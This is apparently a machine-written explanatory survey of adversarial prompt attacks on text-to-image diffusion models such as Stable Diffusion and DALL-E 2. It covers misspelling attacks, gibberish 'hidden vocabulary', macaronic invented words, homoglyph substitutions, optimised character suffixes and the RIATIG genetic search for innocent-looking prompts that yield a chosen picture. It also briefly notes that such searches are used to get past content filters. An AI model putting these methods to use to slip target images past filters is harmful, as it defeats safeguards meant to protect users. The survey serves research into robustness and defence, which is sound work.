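# Prompts that force an image generator to draw a chosen picture, and misspellings that make it draw the wrong one

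## How a prompt becomes a picture, and what counts as an attack on it

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description into a picture. The user types a prompt, such as "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky", and the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. For most users the prompt is the only control, and researchers have shown that it is less dependable than it looks. With some computing time, a person can find a prompt that seems to describe one thing but produces a chosen picture of something else. A small misspelling can also make the model leave out what the user asked for.

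Most of this research concerns Stable Diffusion, a 2022 generator that anyone can download and inspect, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). The red ball example also comes from this research. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to illustrate misspelled prompts, such as "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky". Following the correctly spelled prompt through the generator helps explain why the misspelled one might cause trouble.

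### From letters to tokens

Before Stable Diffusion makes a picture, a small program called a tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so the part that makes the picture never receives any letters. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the tokeniser from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 entries, according to *The Market in the Model* (2026). Frequent words have their own entries, and the tokeniser assembles everything else from fragments.

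The usual way to build such a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes. A program splits a large body of text into single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours, merges it into a new token, and repeats. To encode a new text, the tokeniser splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The result is a list of numbers that contains no information about spelling. You can't tell from the numbers for "ball" and "bell" that both words end in a double l, or that they are spelled more like each other than like "grass".

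All ten words of the red-ball sentence are common enough to be single tokens. A misspelling has no entry in the tokeniser's vocabulary, so the tokeniser splits it into fragments. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives examples from the tokeniser of BERT, a language model by Google. "Nature" is one token, but "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". "Rather" is also one token, but "rathee" becomes "rat", an unrelated word, and "hee". BERT's tokeniser takes the longest match from the left, while CLIP's merges pairs, so CLIP's may split the same words in different places. Byte-pair tokenisers have the same weakness, though. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), one extra s in "assembly" means the word is no longer a single token and leaves the rare fragment "sembly".

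Misspelling affects some words less than others. *Adv-BERT* (2020) gives the example of "robustnesss", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "robust", "ness" and "s". The correct word was already split into "robust" and "ness", so the error only adds a third piece. *TokSuite* (2025) reports a similar pattern across tokenisers, where a changed character tends to do more harm to those that keep whole words together than to those that use small pieces throughout. This is a problem for picture prompts, which rely heavily on short, common nouns.

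### What the text encoder can repair

The generator may still draw the right picture when a word is broken into several tokens. The tokens go next into the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for a token, a text or a picture. The encoder looks up a starting embedding for each token (768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1) and passes them all through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position draw information from the positions before it. The last fragment of a broken word can therefore collect information from the earlier fragments, so the network may be able to reconstruct the word.

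Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for this repair inside Llama2-7B, a language model by Meta. They took words that have their own token, split them into pieces ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and ran the pieces through the model after 100 tokens of the original text. At each layer, they checked which vocabulary entry was closest to the vector at the last piece. Around layer 15, it was the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they instead introduced typos by swapping two neighbouring characters, deleting one or inserting one, the model recovered the correct word only about 40% of the time. Removing the preceding text lowered these rates only slightly, so the shortness of a typical prompt is probably not the main obstacle to this repair.

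*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds that a language model combines the fragments of a word in two stages in its early layers. Attention first writes a signal from the earlier fragments into the position of the last one, and the feed-forward part of the layer then combines that signal with the last fragment's embedding. The method covers only correctly spelt words that also exist as single tokens, so it doesn't show what happens to misspellings such as "skky".

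All of this evidence comes from language models, and the percentages may not hold for CLIP. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1 has twelve layers, fewer than Llama2-7B goes through before its repair rate peaks, and it was trained to match captions with pictures rather than to continue text. Gao and colleagues explain the harm of character-level changes without considering repair: the change forces the model to process several unrelated embeddings in place of the right one. Kaplan's result suggests that a model sometimes repairs the word and sometimes doesn't, which would fit a generator that draws the right picture despite one typo and the wrong picture after another.

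### CLIP and its similarity score

CLIP consists of two encoders, one for text and one for pictures, and each puts out a single embedding. OpenAI trained the pair on about 400 million pictures with their captions from the web, so that a picture and its own caption get similar embeddings, compared with the other captions and pictures in the data. The measure of similarity is the cosine, which Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, write for two embeddings u and v as

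sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This CLIP similarity is the field's standard measure for comparing a text with a picture, two pictures with each other, or two texts. For example, Gao and colleagues multiply the cosine between the original prompt and each picture by 100, set negative values to zero and average over 15 pictures.

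CLIP similarity uses one embedding for the entire text, whereas Stable Diffusion uses the encoder's output at every position. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) pads its prompts to 77 tokens, the most that CLIP supports, with 768 numbers for each token. The image-generating network therefore works from 59,136 numbers, and CLIP similarity from 768. This matters for many of the attacks, because two prompts can have very similar single embeddings and still differ in the full output that Stable Diffusion uses.

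### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows a design by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). The design saves computation mainly by working on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. An autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink pictures and restore them, turns a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, about one forty-eighth as many numbers as in the original.

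In training, a program adds random noise to the latent of a real picture, and a second network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the caption by reducing the squared error of its predictions. After training, the network can start from pure noise and remove it in steps. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give 1,000 as a common number of steps for the original procedure; later methods skip most of them, and 25 can be enough.

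The random starting noise is called the seed. The same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture, perhaps with the ball on the left or with more sky. A prompt therefore produces a distribution of pictures, and anyone who wants to know what it does has to look at several.

The prompt comes in at every step through cross-attention, for which Rombach and colleagues give the formula

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

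Each place in the latent grid supplies a query, a row of Q. Each of the 77 text embeddings supplies a key, a row of K, and a value, a row of V. The product QKᵀ scores how well each place matches each token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax turns the scores at each place into weights that add up to one. Each place then receives the sum of the values, multiplied by those weights. The network does this at several scales; *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) lists grids of 64, 32, 16 and 8 places a side. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) maps the weights for the words "bear" and "bird" in a picture by Google's generator Imagen, showing which part of the picture each word governs. If "ball" has been split into fragments and the encoder has not recovered the word, no position holds a clear representation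 of a ball for the network to draw on the grass.

There is one more turn of the screw, known as classifier-free guidance. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

noise used = noise without prompt + α · (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the condition that α is greater than 1. Guidance makes pictures follow their prompts more closely, but it should also amplify the effect of a wrong encoding, since the same formula applies whether the encoding is right or wrong. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass, without using the prompt.

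### Two problems with different goals

A targeted attack is a change to the prompt meant to produce a particular picture, object or style. For a target picture y\*, one can write it as an optimisation problem:

maximise, over prompts p, the average over seeds s of sim(G(p, s), y\*)
subject to sim(p, c\*) ≤ τ

Here G(p, s) is the picture that the generator makes from prompt p and seed s, c\* is the target's caption, and τ is a threshold that the attacker sets. The second line is a stealth constraint, which requires the prompt to look ordinary and not name the target. Without it, the attacker could simply type the caption.

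*Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024) instead targets a category, such as pizza or tractor, and counts an attack as successful if an image classifier puts the picture in that category. The attack starts from an innocent prompt on another subject. The altered prompt must stay similar to the original and contain no word that a keyword detector connects with the target. This goal is easier than producing one particular photograph of a tractor, because any tractor will do. Other researchers use the same kind of search to get past content filters, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues reserves the word "targeted" for that use.

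An untargeted attack succeeds if the picture no longer shows what the prompt asked for. A prompt for a dog that yields a cat is a success here and a failure for somebody who wanted a tractor. Gao and colleagues put the problem like this, with c for the original prompt and c′ for the altered one:

maximise, over c′, D(p(x | c′) ‖ p(x | c))
subject to d(c, c′) ≤ ε

Here p(x | c) is the distribution of pictures x that prompt c yields over all seeds, and D is a divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. D compares distributions rather than single pictures because two seeds give different pictures even when the prompt is unchanged. No one can write these distributions down, so Gao and colleagues estimate the divergence from a few pictures from each.

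The remaining symbol, d, measures how much the text has changed, and ε is the largest change that the attacker may make. A common choice for d is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The misspelling "skky" is at distance 1 from "sky", and "rde" is at distance 2 from "red" because swapping two letters counts as two replacements. The whole misspelt sentence is thus at distance 3. Gao and colleagues also give a version with look-alike characters, "A rêd ball 0n green grass", at distance 2, and one by sound, with "read" for "red" and "SKY" for "sky", at distance 4. Edit distance is only a rough guide to what a person notices, since the capitals in "SKY" account for three of those four edits but few readers would call them the worst of these errors.

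Even a one-letter edit can change what a prompt means. If "red ball" becomes "red bell", a generator that draws a bell has made no mistake. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore adopt a rule from earlier work on text-to-image models that no edit may create a new English word, which would also exclude "read ball". They avoid attacks that replace whole tokens altogether, citing other researchers who found that 56.5% of such attacks changed the sentence's meaning.

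The attacks covered here change only the text given to an image generator. They differ from "typographic attacks", which put words inside an image to make an image-recognition model misidentify what it shows. For example, the model reports an iPod when the image shows an apple with a paper label reading "iPod".

### Why text resists, and who can attack it

Researchers have known for years how to fool an image classifier. Pixels are numbers, so an attacker can change them by tiny amounts. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error fastest, and shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. In their tests on images, Abad Rocamora and colleagues allow a change of at most 2/255 per value, which a viewer will hardly see.

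Text is discrete, so a small step along the gradient doesn't lead to anything that can be typed. There is no token halfway between "ball" and "bell", for example. Every change is also visible to anyone who reads the prompt. The number of possible changes is large too. With 49,152 tokens to choose from, there are about 3 × 10²³ ways to add five tokens to a prompt. Single-letter edits are far fewer, roughly 2,200 for the red-ball sentence if only the 26 lower-case letters are allowed, but there are over two million ways to combine two edits.

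Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust them directly by following gradients. One alternative is to search by generating candidate prompts, scoring them, keeping the best and varying those. Genetic algorithms work like this, and so do programs that try out realistic typos. The other is to follow gradients through the embeddings, which are continuous, and then project the result back to the nearest real tokens so that somebody can type it.

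The attacks available depend on how much of the model the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees all of it and can compute gradients anywhere. But as the survey by Zhang and colleagues notes, calculating the finished picture from the prompt takes a lot of computation, and some attackers skip the picture and push the text embeddings apart instead. In a grey-box attack, the attacker sees only part of the model, usually the text encoder. Zhang, Wang and Liu choose this setting, which is realistic. The model card on Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1* page describes the text encoder as fixed and pretrained, meaning that the generator's makers used CLIP's unchanged. A teaching notebook, *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, loads the tokeniser and the text encoder from OpenAI's own release of CLIP. An attacker who knows that a service runs on Stable Diffusion 1 can therefore download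 its text encoder within minutes, even if the service keeps everything else private.

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the pictures the generator returns and cannot compute gradients. Searching for a prompt takes many pictures, because each candidate must be run with several seeds before its score is reasonably reliable. Testing all 2,200 single-letter edits of the red-ball sentence at 15 pictures each would take 33,000 pictures, so black-box attackers have to guess which few changes are worth trying.

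## Invented words, look-alike letters and five added characters

The first prompt attacks on image generators date from 2022, and most began as black-box guesswork. Outsiders could only send prompts to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that takes its text embeddings from CLIP, and look at the pictures that came back. So they tried prompts no ordinary user would type, such as gibberish, words glued together from several languages, and letters from other alphabets. The experiments used DALL-E 2, a smaller open model called DALL-E mini, and Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. These models are old now, and the results don't describe current generators. The results matter mostly because they led to the field's main explanation, that the weakness lies in the text encoder.

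### A hidden vocabulary?

When asked for a picture with words in it, DALL-E 2 usually drew gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) started with a prompt such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the gibberish from the resulting picture, and used it as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", from the same picture, produced birds. When they repeated the experiment, they found "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which sometimes produced bugs. They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have its own hidden vocabulary.

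To test whether these strings work like words, Daras and Dimakis put "eating" between the bird string and the bug string, and some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They also asked for the bird string in several artistic styles and got flying creatures, though sometimes insects instead of birds. In a third test, they asked for a picture of two whales talking about food, then used the whales' gibberish as a prompt and got pictures of seafood.

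Other people with access to DALL-E 2 soon objected. Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* reported that Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, got undersea creatures and rocks when he added "3D render" to the bug string. A real word for bugs should still produce bugs when the style changes. Hilton also repeated the whale experiment until he got readable lettering, "Evve waeles". According to IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*, he took this for nonsense or a corruption of "whales", and thought Daras's seafood result was luck. He conceded that the bird string produced birds every time.

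AI Weirdness' blog post *Reading tea leaves* describes what is probably the more damaging test. When given "wltlttf", a garbled paint name from an old neural network, DALL-E 2 also returned a clear, recognisable set of pictures. This is to be expected. The same string always gives the same text embedding, and the generator has to draw something for it, so the pictures will tend to resemble each other whether or not the string is a word in any vocabulary. Demonstrating a hidden vocabulary would require showing that the gibberish matches the caption it came from more often than random letters do, and Daras and Dimakis report no such comparison. Their best example doesn't match its caption, since the bird string came from a prompt about vegetables. They suggest that the farmers were talking about birds that interfere with their crops, but one could tell a similar story about almost anything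 found on a farm.

Daras and Dimakis concede much of this in the paper. Only about half of the pictures for the bug string showed bugs or pests, some strings gave random pictures, and finding a robust string took a lot of experimentation. They reply that even a few such strings would be a serious problem, because wildly unpredictable behavior is a concern even when it is rare. That seems right, but it justifies studying the strings, not calling them a vocabulary. They also conjecture that the strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder, so that the embedding of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" happens to be close to that of "bird".

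Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggests how "Apoploe" might have become associated with birds. The word contains "apo" and "plo", which begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver bird families. CLIP's tokeniser splits all of these words into fragments, and Millière points out that the gibberish shares its initial tokens with the Latin names. If those tokens often appeared in captions under photographs of birds, the encoder could have learned to associate them with birds. Millière offers this only as a possible and perhaps partial explanation, but it requires nothing beyond the ordinary tokeniser.

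### Words made from pieces of other words

Daras and Dimakis could not choose what their strings would produce, because they had to take whatever gibberish DALL-E 2 drew and test it as a prompt. Millière wanted to choose the subject first and then make a string for it. His first method, macaronic prompting, joins pieces of words from several languages.

His first example mixes four words for birds: the Italian uccelli, the French oiseaux, the German Vögel and the Spanish pájaros. Take "ucc" from the Italian word, "oise" from the French, "gel" from the German and "jaros" from the Spanish, and join them in that order:

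ucc + oise + gel + jaros = uccoisegeljaros

DALL-E 2 drew birds for this prompt. Millière's explanation is that image captions from the web come in many languages, even when nobody meant to collect multilingual ones, so a model learns to connect fragments of the foreign words with the same pictures.

The tokeniser merges letters by its own rules, so it may not split an invented word where Millière joined the pieces. He found that this hardly mattered. He made "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" from arbitrary chunks of the same four words, ignoring CLIP's token boundaries, and they worked just as well. The encoder apparently needs only enough familiar material in roughly the right place, which would fit the partial repair of broken words that Kaplan and colleagues observed in a language model.

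He gives nine more examples, from "insekafetti" for bugs to "falaiscoglieklippantilado" for a cliff. The invented words can also be used in English sentences, with some success. "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" is meant to produce a lizard eating a butterfly, which few people would guess without knowing the trick.

The second method, evocative prompting, uses an invented word that resembles a class of names and doesn't need to contain pieces of words for the subject. For example, "Valtorigiano" starts like Valdagno and ends like Fabriano, both real Italian towns, and the generators drew typical views of an old Italian town. Nothing in the name means "town" or "old", but its combination of letters is common in Italian place names. "Woldenbüchel" likewise produced images of a German or Austrian village.

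Evocative prompting alone gives the attacker only rough control, so Millière also combined it with recognisable English. The prompt "cutiosus adorablensis" adds endings like those of Latin species names to "cute" and "adorable". The endings suggest an organism and the English stems suggest what kind, and DALL-E 2 drew cute mammals. "Flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects. Anyone who reads English can see roughly what such a prompt is for, so it does little to hide the attacker's intent.

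Some of the invented words also worked on DALL-E mini, which has a different tokeniser and isn't a diffusion model. Others produced unrelated pictures. "Farpapmaripterling", which gave butterflies in DALL-E 2, gave mushrooms in DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling", made from much the same pieces, gave butterflies in both. "Voiscellpajaraux" and the lizard word produced houses. Millière suggests that DALL-E mini may have drawn French-looking buildings because the whole string looked French, whereas DALL-E 2 responded to the pieces. This is plausible, but it also shows how hard the results are to predict, since the same string can count as a failure of one method or a success of the other, depending on the picture.

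He also speculates that larger models may be more vulnerable, because they learn stronger associations between fragments and pictures. His evidence is that some words worked on DALL-E 2 but not on DALL-E mini, and he found none that did the reverse. The two models differ in almost everything, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Millière calls his experiments preliminary, and he shows small sets of pictures without counting successes. In *RIATIG*, Liu, Wu and colleagues object that neither the gibberish nor the invented words provide a reliable way to find a prompt for a given target, and that a human reader would spot them at once. They designed their own genetic search to solve both problems and compared it with earlier attacks.

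### One letter from another alphabet

A reader notices "uccoisegeljaros" but may miss a look-alike character. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate entries for the Latin A (U+0041), the Greek Α (U+0391) and the Cyrillic А (U+0410). The three letters look identical on most screens, but a tokeniser receives different input for each.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, replaced single letters with look-alikes from other alphabets and found that the pictures shifted towards the culture of the new letter's alphabet. The prompt "A city in bright sunshine" gave cities in various styles when written with ordinary letters. When a Greek Α replaced the article "A", which adds almost nothing to the sentence's meaning, DALL-E 2 drew Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked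 like Athens. The Scandinavian Å, which is easier to spot, gave cities by the water. "A photo of a flag" normally produced American flags, but produced Greek ones when the article was replaced with the Greek letter.

A look-alike character can also make an object disappear. Struppek and colleagues replaced the B of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with the Cyrillic В, and DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the clock tower. For New York they had to replace both the N and the Y, since one intact word could still identify the city. They say that across numerous queries they could hide any object with characters from any non-Latin script, but they give no success rate.

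For the cultural shift they did devise a measure, which they call Relative Bias. They wrote prompts with a gap, such as "A small # town". They generated pictures once with the gap closed and once with the foreign character in it, using the same seed on Stable Diffusion. Then they compared both pictures with a sentence that names the culture outright, in this case "A small Greek town":

Relative Bias = average of [S(x̃, z) − S(x, z)] / S(x, z)

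Here S is CLIP similarity, z is the sentence that names the culture, x is the picture from the plain prompt and x̃ is the picture from the prompt with the foreign character. A value of 50% means that the character raised the similarity by half on average. Struppek and colleagues used ten prompts about people, ten about buildings and ten about other subjects such as food, with ten pictures per prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the Greek character mainly affected pictures of buildings, the Korean and African ones strongly affected pictures of people, and the Cyrillic one had the weakest effect overall.

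In this test, however, the character stands alone in the gap, like an extra adjective, instead of replacing a letter inside a word, so a reader would notice a stray "ο" before "town". The measurements show how strongly a visible foreign character can influence the picture. The evidence that a hidden replacement does the same comes from the example pictures.

The effect was smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on 1.5. The Cyrillic and African characters did almost nothing there, although the Korean one seemed to do more. Struppek and colleagues scored the pictures with an open version of CLIP so that the scores would not depend on the CLIP inside Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 2.1 takes its text encoder from that open version, so its scores are not independent in the same way. Long, detailed prompts weakened the effect, sometimes until it vanished. Explicit details that conflicted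 with it, such as blond hair, also weakened it.

### Where the association comes from

The tokeniser alone probably explains why Big Ben disappears. With a Cyrillic В, "Ben" no longer matches its usual vocabulary entry, and the encoder receives fragments that it may not be able to piece back together. But replacing "A" with a look-alike should only remove the article from the sentence, so the tokeniser doesn't explain why the city becomes Greek.

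Struppek and colleagues attribute this shift to the training data. CLIP learned from captions that were mostly in English, with occasional words in other scripts. A caption with Greek letters is more likely than most to accompany a picture of something Greek. Because training rewards the text encoder for using any clue that helps match a caption with its picture, the encoder learns to treat a Greek letter as evidence of a Greek subject. A single Greek letter in an English sentence is enough to trigger this association.

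To test whether the association is in the encoder, they first looked at the embeddings of single characters and found that characters from the same script lie close together. They then subtracted the embedding of the Latin "o" from that of a foreign character and added the difference to the embedding of a plain English prompt, "A man sitting at a table". The pictures took on features of the foreign culture, although the prompt contained only Latin letters.

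They also ran a statistical test designed to find bias in word embeddings. It compares two sets of characters, such as ten Latin letters and ten Greek ones, using two groups of words, such as "USA" and "Berlin" in one and "Athens" and "Crete" in the other. Each word's score is its average cosine with the Latin letters minus its average cosine with the Greek ones. The effect size is the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations, and it can't exceed 2. For CLIP it was 1.81 for Greek, 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for a set of African letters, all statistically significant. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant effect for any of them.

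A model trained on a lot of Greek text should be less likely to associate one Greek letter with Athens, so the multilingual result fits the explanation. It supports the explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data and Struppek and colleagues couldn't check which pictures accompany Greek letters in it. They also tested the multilingual encoder only on embeddings, not inside a generator, so its advantage for actual pictures remains an assumption.

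The letter "ọ", with a dot below, belongs to both Vietnamese and an alphabet for African languages. It moved DALL-E 2 towards Vietnamese subjects and Stable Diffusion towards African ones. Nothing in the character itself favours either reading, so the difference must come from the models and what they learned.

### Teaching the encoder that two letters are the same

If the association is in the text encoder, it should be possible to remove it there and leave the rest of the generator alone. Struppek and colleagues call their way of doing this homoglyph unlearning. They start with two copies of the encoder. One, E, stays fixed and acts as a teacher. The other, E′, continues training to minimise

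L = − avg S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ avg S(E(z′), E′(z′ ⊕ h))

S is again the cosine, z and z′ are ordinary English prompts, and z′ ⊕ h is the prompt z′ with one letter replaced by the look-alike h. The first term keeps the new encoder close to the old one on normal text. The second trains it to give the altered prompt the same embedding that the old encoder gave the unaltered one. Without the first term, the new encoder's embeddings could drift away from those the picture-making network was trained on, and the whole generator might need retraining.

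The repair took only 500 training steps, each with 128 ordinary prompts and another 128 for each of five look-alikes of the letter "o". It removed nearly all of the Relative Bias and barely changed picture quality. FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), went from 17.05 to 17.22.

This is also the best evidence that the encoder causes the cultural shift, because Struppek and colleagues changed nothing else. But the repair covers only five characters, and a fair number of the more than 149,000 in Unicode resemble Latin letters. They also tested the repair only on the cultural shift, so it is unclear how well it would bring back a hidden object.

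They mention a simpler remedy, a program that detects characters from other scripts and warns the user or replaces them with Latin ones. This would stop the attack without changing the model, but if applied strictly it would also prevent people from writing names in their own language. Some users may also want the effect. A model that draws American flags by default is already biased, and Struppek and colleagues point out that users can push against that bias by including a letter from their own script.

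Finding a useful look-alike by hand is slow because many replacements do nothing or change the wrong part of the picture. *Character As Pixels* (2023) automates the search with a black-box method called CharGrad. To make Stable Diffusion draw a brown dog on a lawn in another colour, CharGrad first replaces the letters of "brown" at random. It then restores them one by one, starting with the most conspicuous replacements, for as long as the attack still works. Next, it tries a few other characters in each remaining position and uses their scores to estimate which kind of replacement helps. The score rises as the picture's CLIP similarity to "brown" falls relative to its similarity to the rest of the prompt, which should preserve the dog and the lawn. On 1,000 captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned pictures, CharGrad changed 17% of the characters in the attacked words, against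 25% for the next best method. With all rounds of refinement, it used an average of 220 queries per attack, against 579 for LeapAttack, an adapted text attack. The main measure of success favours CharGrad because it comes from the same score that CharGrad optimises.

### Five characters chosen without drawing a picture

Even 220 queries per prompt is a lot if each one means generating a picture. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, do without pictures during the search altogether. Their attack is grey-box and requires only the CLIP text encoder. It adds a meaningless word of up to five characters to the end of the prompt, as in "A snake and a young man C63RR", and chooses it to solve

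minimise, over x′, cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

where x is the original prompt, x′ the prompt with the added characters, and τ the text encoder. In other words, the attacker looks for the five characters that turn the text embedding furthest from where it was, and hopes that the picture will follow.

The 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can form about 7.7 billion five-character strings, too many to try them all. Zhuang and colleagues compare three ways of searching. The first, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the text encoder's gradients to choose tokens from a list of candidates over 100 steps. The second is a greedy search, which picks the five characters that reduce the cosine the most. The third is a genetic algorithm with 20 strings in each of 50 generations, or about 1,000 strings per attack. The text encoder can score each string far faster than Stable Diffusion could draw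 an image from it.

They tested the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 simple prompts that ChatGPT wrote and ten pictures for each. The score is the CLIP similarity between the picture and the original prompt, so a lower score means a more successful attack. The table also gives scores for a second version of the attack, which tries to remove a single object. Those scores are the similarity between the picture and that object alone.

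| Added characters | Similarity to the original prompt | Similarity to the object to be removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Five at random | 0.271 | 0.223 |
| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| PGD | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Adding five random characters to the end of a prompt lowered the score by only 0.006, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 mostly tolerated them. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues say this finding shows that five random characters can significantly alter the picture, which is wrong on this evidence. The damage comes from choosing the characters by search. The greedy method probably did worst because the tokeniser merges neighbouring characters, so each character's effect depends on those around it, and five that work well separately may not work well together.

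It is harder to tell what a drop from 0.277 to 0.203 means for somebody who wanted a bicycle. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how often the subject was missing, or what score an unrelated picture would get. The scores also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 for the genetic algorithm. The example pictures they print do show large changes, but they may not be typical.

In one case, the genetic algorithm added a string beginning "E$9" to "A black bicycle against a brick wall", and the pictures contained something like the robot from the film WALL-E. The researchers suspected that the encoder had simply combined "wall" with the "E" after it, which would make the attack little more than a pun, so they tested the pun directly. The untouched prompt scored 0.293. Adding "E" gave 0.297, adding "WALLE" gave 0.291, and changing "wall" to "wall-E" gave 0.285 and only occasionally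 produced a robot. The algorithm's string gave 0.217, so its other characters must have caused much of the drop, though nobody can tell how by looking at them.

### Removing one object

The second version of the attack starts by finding out which numbers in the embedding respond to the object. To remove the young man from the picture with the snake, Zhuang and colleagues had ChatGPT write ten sentences of the form "A bird flew high in the sky and a young man". They then deleted "and a young man" from each one and subtracted the embedding of the shortened sentence from that of the full one. This gives ten lists of differences, d₁ to d₁₀. A dimension j, one position in the embedding, counts as a key dimension if

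|Σᵢ sign(dᵢⱼ)| > εn

with n = 10 and ε = 0.9. Each sentence thus casts a vote of +1 or −1, depending on whether the young man raised or lowered the number in that position. Zhuang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but ten such votes can only add up to an even number, so a total above 9 requires all ten to agree. If the signs were random, about one dimension in 500 would still pass.

The attack then minimises the same cosine as before, but only over the key dimensions:

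minimise, over x′, cos(τ(x) ⊙ I, τ(x′) ⊙ I)

I is a list with a 1 for every key dimension and a 0 for every other. ⊙ multiplies the two lists position by position, which removes all other dimensions from the calculation. The search can still change them, but this doesn't affect the result. In the published examples, a bicycle disappears while the brick wall behind it stays, and a plate disappears from under an apple.

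Zhuang and colleagues call this a targeted attack, but the attacker can choose only what to remove. Nothing in the formula pulls the embedding towards another subject, so the attacker can't have a bicycle replaced with a tractor, for example. The scores also fall less than in the first version, by 0.043 for the genetic algorithm compared with 0.074 before. They measure only whether the object has gone, so the claim that the rest of the picture stays much the same rests on the examples.

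Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the weakness of these generators is rooted in the text encoder. Their experiment shows that an attacker who knows only the encoder can spoil the picture, so a fault in the encoder is enough. It cannot show whether that is the only fault, because an attack that searches only the encoder could never have found a weakness anywhere else. Later work with misspellings tested this directly. The repair by Struppek and colleagues is stronger evidence for blaming the encoder, but it has a similar gap. Once the encoder gives a Greek Α the same embedding as a Latin A, the rest of the generator receives the same input for both letters, so the repair cannot show how well it would have handled a slightly wrong one.

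## A genetic search for ordinary-looking prompts that yield a target picture

RIATIG, the attack by Liu and colleagues, is meant to produce a chosen picture from a prompt that passes for ordinary English with a few typing errors. Millière could also choose the subject of a picture with his invented words, but nobody would mistake them for English. Zhuang and colleagues could remove an object from a picture but couldn't replace it with one they chose.

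The attacker gives the program a target picture, its caption, and a start sentence about something else. In the demonstration that Liu and colleagues published with their code, the start sentence is "a herd of cows that are grazing on the grass" and the caption is "a large red and white boat floating on top of a lake". A genetic algorithm misspells some words in the start sentence and replaces others until the generator draws something like the boat.

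### The search

The search follows the general pattern of a targeted attack. Liu and colleagues maximise S(G(p), y\*), the CLIP similarity between the picture from prompt p and the target picture y\*. The distance between the prompt and the target's caption, calculated as 1 minus the cosine of their CLIP embeddings, must exceed a threshold. They don't average over seeds, so a single picture can decide a prompt's score. These conditions don't require natural English, which has to come from the changes the program is allowed to make and from a clean-up at the end.

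The search runs as follows:

1. Make 300 mutated copies of the start sentence, generate a picture from each, and score it by its similarity to the target picture.
2. Keep the 25 prompts with the highest scores.
3. Pick two of these as parents, giving higher scores a better chance, and combine them into a new sentence.
4. Mutate this child with probability pₘ, which starts at 0.8.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 50 children. Save every child whose picture is close enough to the target and whose wording is far enough from the caption.
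6. Score the children and return to step 2. After the last round, clean up the saved prompts.

Most of the selection happens when the program cuts the 50 prompts to 25. The program then chooses parents by applying a softmax to the 25 scores, but the scores are cosines and differ too little for this to favor the better prompts much. A prompt that scores 0.8 is only e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 0.6.

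The mutation probability changes from round to round:

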